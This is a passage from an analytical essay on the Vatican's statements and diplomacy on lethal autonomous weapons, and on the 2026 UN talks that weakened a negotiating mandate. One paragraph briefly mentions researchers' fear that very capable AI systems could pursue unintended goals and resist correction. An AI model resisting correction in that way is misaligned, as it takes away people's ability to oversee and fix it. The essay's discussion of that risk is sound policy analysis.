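Much of their text is quotation. Filipović's essay *Antiqua et nova*, which shares the note's title, describes the note as a summary of earlier Vatican statements. The "grave ethical concern" about autonomous weapons and the warning that remote control leads to an "even more cold and detached approach" to war come from the 2024 peace message. The call to reconsider development, the ban on use and the sentence about machines that choose to kill come from the G7 address. Such phrases recur in Vatican diplomacy. In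 February 2026 a Vatican official, Daniel Pacho, quoted the "cold and detached" line to the Conference on Disarmament, a separate forum in Geneva, while repeating the call for a moratorium, according to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026).

The note supplies the definition that Francis had left out, describing the weapons as able to identify and strike targets "without direct human intervention". It also says that by making war easier to wage, they make it harder to treat war as a last resort, as Catholic teaching requires.

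The note's main departure from the G7 address is a paragraph on existential risk, the possibility that AI could threaten the survival of "entire regions or even of humanity itself". The note attributes this worry to some AI researchers and considers it serious, but its reasoning is weak. It calls the move from machines that kill precisely to machines capable of mass destruction "a small step", though a drone that can recognize one man is far from a weapon that can destroy a region. The researchers usually fear instead that very capable systems will pursue goals nobody intended and resist correction. Such a system would not have to start out as a weapon. The next paragraph treats misuse by malicious people as the more pressing danger.

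The note also reports that Francis "has urgently called for" the ban, but the two departments themselves ask for "a clear stand" against applications that inherently threaten life and dignity. They want the development and deployment of AI in armaments to undergo "the highest levels of ethical scrutiny". Deployment would need no scrutiny if all military AI were forbidden, so the departments evidently expected some to remain. A Catholic engineer at an arms company could conclude from the note that the work is permissible if somebody examines it carefully enough.

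### Leo XIV's encyclical and his appeal to Geneva

Leo XIV gave the subject more doctrinal weight in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which he presented on May 25, 2026. He wrote that the decision to use lethal force "cannot be delegated to opaque or ..." and must remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes this sentence, the encyclical's main one on weapons, alongside Francis's.

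Francis had condemned machines that choose, and Leo shifted the condemnation to people who hand over a decision. Leo's wording makes it clearer who is at fault and also covers the decision support systems that a ban on autonomous weapons would miss. If software marks a house as an enemy command post and an officer approves the strike within ten seconds, unable to see why the house was marked, an opaque process has effectively made the decision, as it may for the judge in Francis's example.

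Another passage of the encyclical, quoted in PCH24.pl's *Stolica Apostolska podkreśla* (2026), rules out entrusting artificial systems with lethal or other irreversible decisions. That principle applies well beyond war, and would presumably cover a program that decided which patient received a donated liver.

The encyclical is less specific about remedies. *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare*, from the US Conference of Catholic Bishops, lists the encyclical's three requirements. A clear chain of responsibility must lead to a human being, lethal force must stay under human control, and countries must together build rules that curb the arms race and protect civilians and infrastructure. A government could agree to all three without supporting a new treaty. American officials, for example, could claim that their existing directive already satisfies the first two.

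At the launch Leo used stronger language, saying AI "needs to be disarmed". According to Mares, in *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be ‘disarmed’*, he had reached this view after talking with industry leaders, some of whom warned him of autonomous weapons beyond effective human governance. Taken literally, the phrase would exclude AI from armed forces altogether. The Holy See later gave it a more modest meaning, that some technical possibilities need restraint or common limits when they endanger human dignity and peace.

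On October 30, 2026, two weeks before the Review Conference, Leo encouraged the states meeting in Geneva to "take concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons". *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) also quotes him as preferring a reliable system to a very powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee. He opposed giving machines legal personhood because people harmed by them would then face "a faceless entity" instead of someone who could be held responsible. This appeal was more direct than the G7 address, since Leo named the meeting where governments could act. But "steps toward banning" is a cautious phrase, and a state could claim to have taken such a step by agreeing to another year of talks.

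### The position paper of November 2026

The Holy See's proposal to the conference was more precise. According to Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, it sought a moratorium on developing and using all such weapons while governments negotiated a binding agreement. It also sought "a clear and specific prohibition" on weapons that target human beings and on those whose use "can be expected to cause accidental human casualties". The agreement would regulate the rest. The diplomats also warned that opposing sides' algorithms could interact in unforeseen ways and set off a "rapid and uncontrollable escalation".

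The paper is dated November 19 (Catholic World Report, *Holy See to UN weapons conference*, 2026). That was the fourth day of a five-day meeting, probably too late to change any government's instructions if delegates had not seen a draft beforehand.

The ban on targeting people is fairly clear and resembles the ICRC's recommendation, but the clause on accidental casualties is very unclear. If "human casualties" means civilians, the clause is much stricter than the rule of proportionality, which allows some civilian deaths. Firing an autonomous missile at an ammunition depot would break the new rule if the user expected it to kill even one night watchman. If the phrase includes soldiers, the clause might also prohibit the Harpy, since enemy radars often have crews, though it is odd to call those deaths accidental when the attacker expects them. Negotiators would have to settle these questions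 before they could use the text.

The moratorium may be the most demanding part of the proposal, even though it is temporary. If it covered every weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, navies would have to switch off the automatic mode of their missile defenses during the talks, which could continue indefinitely under the consensus rule. The diplomats may have intended an exception for purely defensive systems. A halt to development would also be hard to verify, because much of the work is writing software.

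| Date | Text | Ban sought | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Peace message | None stated; asks for human oversight of weapons | A binding treaty on AI in general |
| June 2024 | G7 address | Use of lethal autonomous weapons | More human control, then a ban |
| August 2024 | Balestrero's statement | The same, quoting Francis | A binding instrument, with a moratorium until then |
| January 2025 | *Antiqua et Nova* | The same, quoting Francis | Ethical scrutiny of AI in armaments |
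| May 2026 | *Magnifica Humanitas* | Leaving lethal decisions to opaque or automated processes | Clear human responsibility and shared international rules |
| October 2026 | Leo's appeal | Lethal autonomous weapons | "Concrete steps" by states in Geneva |
| November 2026 | Position paper | Weapons that target people or can be expected to cause accidental casualties | An immediate moratorium, then a binding agreement that also regulates other autonomous weapons |

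The permanent ban has become narrower since 2024. Francis wanted to end the use of lethal autonomous weapons as a class, while the November paper would let governments keep some of them under rules. The test for what to ban has also changed. In 2015 the diplomats wanted to prohibit any lethal weapon that might escape effective control, whereas the 2026 ban depends mostly on whom the weapon is likely to hit. This is easier to write into a treaty, and more governments might accept it. But a weapon that nobody can recall and that attacks only unmanned vehicles in empty country would have failed the 2015 test and might now be legal.

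The Holy See's concerns have grown. The moratorium covers development, which Francis had only wanted governments to reconsider. The November paper also warns, as reported by PCH24.pl, that relying too much on automated assessments can weaken a person's independent judgment even under formal oversight. The ban would not address this, and the proposed remedy is the general principle that technical support must stay subordinate to human judgment. A treaty could go further by requiring whoever approves a strike to see the evidence for it, or by limiting how many targets one person may approve in an hour.

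The meaning of "human control" is no clearer than it was in 2020. Francis asked for "oversight" in the peace message and "control" at the G7. Leo wrote "control" in the encyclical and spoke of "oversight" in October. The difference can matter in practice, because an officer who watches a screen and can call off an attack has oversight but may have too little time or information to control anything. Leo's change of adjective in October, from the encyclical's "self-aware" to "informed", helps somewhat, since it suggests that he wants the person in charge to understand what the weapon is about to do. The diplomats' 2016 test, based on supervision, predictability and environment, would be more useful to a treaty drafter, but Francis did not use it at the G7, and it does not appear in the paragraphs on war in *Antiqua et Nova*.

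## What the campaign has achieved in the weapons talks

Governments do not have to act on an encyclical or a Vatican position paper, so the Holy See must persuade other states to write its demands into law. It tries to do this through its seat in Geneva, allied organizations, meetings with heads of government, bishops in Washington and Brussels, and technology companies. None of these gives it much leverage over the countries that build the weapons.

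### How the Holy See tries to persuade governments

In Geneva the Holy See can propose treaty language like any other party, but it has not led the push for negotiations. Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama submitted a plan in October 2026 to negotiate a new protocol within a year. The Holy See was not a sponsor. A month earlier, 26 governments had debated the next mandate in a session of a preparatory meeting. The automatic transcript of that session in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* has no statement from the Holy See, though it may have spoken in another session.

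The Vatican's main allies outside government are the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups that began work in 2013. One of the coalition's early members was PAX, a Dutch peace organization that grew partly out of the Catholic movement Pax Christi. In 2014 PAX and Pax Christi International collected signatures for a ban from leaders of several faiths. Campaigners can also publish counts of supporters and criticize governments by name, which papal diplomats usually avoid. On the content of a treaty, though, these allies seem to have influenced the Holy See more than it influenced them. The ICRC recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people in 2021, and the Holy See's proposal of November 2026 is close to it.

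The effect of the pope's access to heads of government is harder to assess because the conversations are private. The best test is the G7 summit of June 2024, where Francis spoke. In their communiqué the leaders recognized AI's impact on the military domain and the need for a framework for "responsible development and use". They welcomed the states that had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text launched by the United States in 2023, and encouraged others to join, but they did not call for a ban or a treaty. Officials negotiate such communiqués for months beforehand, so a speech on the day could hardly have changed this one. But the G7 governments' votes at the UN did not change that year either. All seven had supported the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, and they did so again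 in 2024. In 2025 the United States voted against.

Bishops also lobby in Washington and Brussels. In June 2025, five months before that American switch, the US bishops wrote to Congress about AI, including its use in warfare. COMECE, the joint office of the EU's bishops' conferences, took part in the consultation that preceded the EU's AI Act. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes because defense remains mostly a matter for national governments, so bishops who want to change how Europe buys drones have to lobby those governments.

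The Vatican has also approached the companies that make AI. In February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican institute for bioethics, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics with Microsoft, IBM, the Italian government and the UN's food agency. Cisco signed in 2024. The signatories endorsed six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. The Rome Call has no clause on weapons and no means of enforcement, so Microsoft did not breach it by becoming one of four companies to win a share of a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract in 2022. A later three-day Vatican summit on AI security risks ended on July 16, 2026 with experts signing a declaration on limits for AI and nuclear arms, according to Catholic World Report's *Echoing Pope Leo XIV, experts sign Rome declaration on limits for AI* (2026). The experts' support can make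 the proposed limits more credible, but it does not commit their governments to them.

### The General Assembly votes

The UN General Assembly can pass resolutions without consensus, and large majorities there have backed action on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The resolutions go first to its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state. Stop Killer Robots (2023) called that year's text the first UN resolution on the subject. The coalition published the committee's vote counts for the next two years in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), and Løvold (2026) gives the 2026 figures in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

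| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstained | Opponents | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia | A report on states' views |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | Consultations in New York |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Russia and the United States among them | That the CCW finish the elements of an instrument, with a view to negotiations |
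| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | That the CCW "advance to negotiations" |

The full Assembly then votes again, with slightly different totals. In favor were 152 states in 2023 and 166 in 2024, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. The vote in December 2025 was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's record, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

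The majority has barely grown, but its requests have become steadily stronger. In 2023, a government could vote for a report without accepting that any new rule was needed, whereas the 2026 text called for negotiations. Even so, "an instrument" need not be a treaty, and not all 163 governments wanted the instrument to be binding.

The opposition has also changed. Russia has voted no every year, and in 2023 it complained that the text would undermine the CCW's work, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). The American reversal matters more because the United States has the weapons and has allies who pay attention to its position. US diplomats objected to moving toward a global governance regime when they explained a 2025 vote against a related resolution on military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military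 Use of AI*.

### The expert group's report of September 2026

Assembly resolutions cannot make the CCW act, so the majority needed an agreed text in Geneva. The expert group met formally for thirty days over three years under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who kept revising a draft known as the rolling text. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that this draft was good enough to start negotiations. A year later more than 70 states agreed with that statement, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

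The group adopted its final report early on September 5, 2026. It contains a description of autonomous weapons that all parties accept, after a decade in which they had failed to agree on one. The previous December's draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), already covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention, much as the Pentagon's definition does. Russia and the United States also accepted that using such weapons lawfully requires human control and judgment, and that accountability cannot pass to a machine. Vatican diplomats have argued something similar since 2014, but the group had already accepted the point about accountability in 2019.

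The group cut much else to reach consensus. In the preparatory debate recorded by the United Nations, Austria blamed a few delegations that had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil and Ireland regretted losing the requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable and traceable (so that investigators can reconstruct what a weapon did and why). The agreed text also omitted the ICRC's proposed bans on unpredictable weapons and on weapons that target people. The group removed the references to ethics too, which Ireland, Panama and Cuba complained about. This may have been the worst cut for the Holy See, because its main objection is that these weapons would be wrong even if they complied with the law.

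Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise control. On the opening day, its delegate had claimed that some countries and campaigners used humanitarian concerns, "very often invented ones", to justify bans, according to the United Nations transcript (2026). The United States praised the report but wanted more time to work out how existing law applies, and suggested adding technical subgroups and more meeting days. A delegation could want those things in good faith, but they would also suit one that hoped never to reach a treaty.

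### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

When the Review Conference opened on Monday, November 16, states were considering a compromise proposed by Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the committee on new weapons. They would negotiate for fifteen days in each of 2027 and 2028 and produce a draft protocol by the end. Most states supported this. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 that wanted a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). That is the campaign's own count, but the Swiss broadcaster Swissinfo also put the number at nearly 100 (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

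*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Løvold writes for a newsletter of Lex International, a group that advocates for a treaty, and much of the bargaining took place in private.

Russia began by blocking the agenda on Monday. By Thursday evening delegates had put every important part of Schialer's text in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. One proposed alternative to "negotiate" was "consider and formulate", the verbs of the old mandate. On Friday afternoon a new draft called for a "framework protocol", though few delegates seemed to know what that meant. During the night the majority kept making concessions, hoping to win over Russia and the United States. The protocol became an instrument that would mix binding and non-binding provisions, though with "the presumption of a protocol", and then that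 presumption was dropped too.

At about two in the morning, the text still contained a commitment to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. The parties adopted the mandate that Saturday, November 21, and gave themselves until 2028 to fulfil it.

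Accounts differ on who was to blame. Stanciuc's report for The Next Web, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), attributes the failure to Russia, while CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of a stronger text. Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, said only that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Probably the United States and Russia both weakened the draft during the week, and Russia alone held out at the end. The United States had less need to object while Russia was doing so. Both had also resisted references to human control at an earlier session of the expert group, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*.

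Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called the result an empty agreement. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could also be viewed pessimistically, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Earlier mandates suggest that the parties did move a little. In 2021 they told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022), so "elaborate", the verb that replaced "negotiate" in the new mandate, was already five years old. The 2023 mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), and the new mandate is to elaborate the instrument itself. However, the parties have not agreed that it will be binding or that it will prohibit anything, and any one of them can still block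 it in 2028. The Holy See did not get the moratorium or the binding rules it had asked for.

### How much of the majority is Rome's doing

By May 2014 only five states had called for a ban: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Pakistan and the Holy See. Twelve years later about a hundred want a treaty, but there is little evidence that their governments were following the popes.

None of the 26 governments in the September debate mentioned a pope or the Holy See, though Austria, Panama and Cuba cited the joint appeal by Guterres and the ICRC's president. Ministers and UN officials again called for negotiations that month at a forum in New York, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). The forum's sponsors were six governments, the UN human rights office, the ICRC, a group of former leaders called The Elders, and the institute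 itself, which is Tegmark's. A treaty also has public support in countries where few people are Catholic. Løvold noted that 94 percent of British respondents in a poll for the institute supported a treaty to control AI weapons, though a campaign group's poll may not have given respondents much information about the military drawbacks.

All but one of the seven countries that proposed negotiations in October, New Zealand, have large Catholic populations or a strong Catholic heritage, but this is weak evidence of papal influence. Italy and Spain, which are also historically Catholic, praised the expert report in September but did not ask for a mandate to negotiate. Several of the seven have also campaigned against other weapons for decades, so they would probably have taken up this cause anyway.

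Citations are an imperfect test of influence because diplomats drafting a legal text have little reason to quote a pope, particularly in front of delegations from Muslim, Hindu or officially secular countries. In September, Austria's delegate called a negotiating mandate a "legal, ethical, and moral imperative". The Holy See may have helped make such language common in Geneva, or philosophers and campaigners may have done so. The popes have probably done more to draw attention to the issue than to win support for it. ABC News, for instance, carried an Associated Press story on the conference that named Leo among those urging quick action.

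### The treaties campaigners want to copy

The Holy See has had more influence on treaties covering other weapons. In 2007 it joined Norway, Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru in the core group that organized talks on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and leave many unexploded. The group worked outside the CCW, where talks had stalled, and states adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. The Holy See ratified it on the day it opened for signature that December. In 2017 it took part with voting rights in the UN conference that drafted the nuclear ban treaty, and it was again among the first to ratify.

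| Ban | The Holy See's part | Major powers inside | Major powers outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers (1995) | None in the decision; it joined the CCW in 1997 | United States, Russia, China, Britain, France | None of the permanent members of the UN Security Council |
| Cluster munitions (2008) | One of seven organizers | Britain, France, Germany, Japan | United States, Russia, China, India |
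| Nuclear weapons (2017) | Voted for the treaty and ratified it at once | No country with nuclear weapons | All nine nuclear-armed states |

The Holy See's involvement does not necessarily drive military powers away from a treaty, even though it did least for the one that attracted the most of them. When military powers block agreement in a forum that requires consensus, other states leave to negotiate elsewhere, so the resulting treaties lack those powers. In 1995 the Pentagon gave up lasers designed to blind people shortly before the CCW banned them, but it has made no such decision about autonomous weapons.

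Løvold concluded from the November conference that states serious about rules must now pursue them elsewhere. The 2008 treaty shows how that might work, and four of its seven organizers also signed the October proposal. But South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, warned in September against moving the talks out of the CCW, as did South Korea and India. The Holy See has not proposed leaving, but it raises the subject in other forums. Its delegation warned about automated weapons at a conference on the nuclear ban treaty, according to Catholic World Report's *Holy See warns UN nuclear ban conference of rising ‘culture of power’* (2026).

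Even after states join a weapons treaty, they can leave it. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided in 2025 to leave the landmine ban because they feared a Russian attack, and Lithuania also left the cluster munitions treaty. A Vatican diplomat said the Holy See was "deeply concerned" about withdrawals from the two treaties, according to Catholic Culture's *Holy See ‘deeply concerned’ by withdrawals from international weapons treaties*. Poland and Lithuania are among the most Catholic countries in Europe. Their governments presumably knew the Church's view of landmines but decided that Russia was the more pressing problem.

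### Whether stigma works without the major powers

Critics of a ban conclude that moral appeals bind only states that were already willing. Singapore's delegate made a more diplomatic version of this argument in September, saying that many people regard a binding treaty as the gold standard, but that one without the states that build and use these weapons would "hardly be considered effective".

Those states have strategic reasons to hold out. They want weapons that still work under jamming or a very fast attack. A government that gave up autonomous weapons would also have to trust its enemies to do the same, with no reliable way to check their software. Russia also argues that such weapons can reduce harm to civilians, and India told the September meeting that states "inhabit different security realities".

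American policy in 2026 follows the same reasoning. The Pentagon was planning its autonomous warfare command and had asked Congress for about $13 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026. In February it moved to exclude the AI company Anthropic from military work after the company refused to let its models run fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Since the Pentagon resisted such a limit from its own supplier, it is unlikely to accept one from the Vatican.

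Supporters of a ban reply that a treaty can stigmatize a weapon even among states that never join. The United States stayed out of the landmine treaty but has barely used anti-personnel mines since the Gulf War of 1991. It never joined the cluster munitions treaty either, yet in 2016 Textron, the last US manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced that it would stop making them, citing the political climate as well as a lack of orders. Governments that resist a ban on autonomous weapons seem to take the risk of stigma seriously. India asked the September meeting to avoid "stigmatization of emerging technologies". Russia held out against the word "negotiate" in the mandate until half past three in the morning, even though it would have kept its veto over any treaty had the word stayed.

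The restraint has limits. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024, when it thought Ukraine needed them badly enough. Catholic Culture's *Holy See deplores continued production, use of cluster munitions* quotes a Vatican diplomat complaining that countries still make and use cluster munitions. The American record on mines is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks, because an army that attacks from the air far from home has little use for minefields. Stigma probably works best on weapons that armies don't need, and many generals now doubt that they can do without autonomy.

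Autonomous weapons are also harder to stigmatize because their use is harder to prove. A doctor can recognize a landmine injury, and unexploded bomblets stay in the fields for years, but a drone that selected its own target leaves the same wreckage as one that a pilot steered. Whether the Kargu-2 drones in Libya selected their own targets is still disputed.
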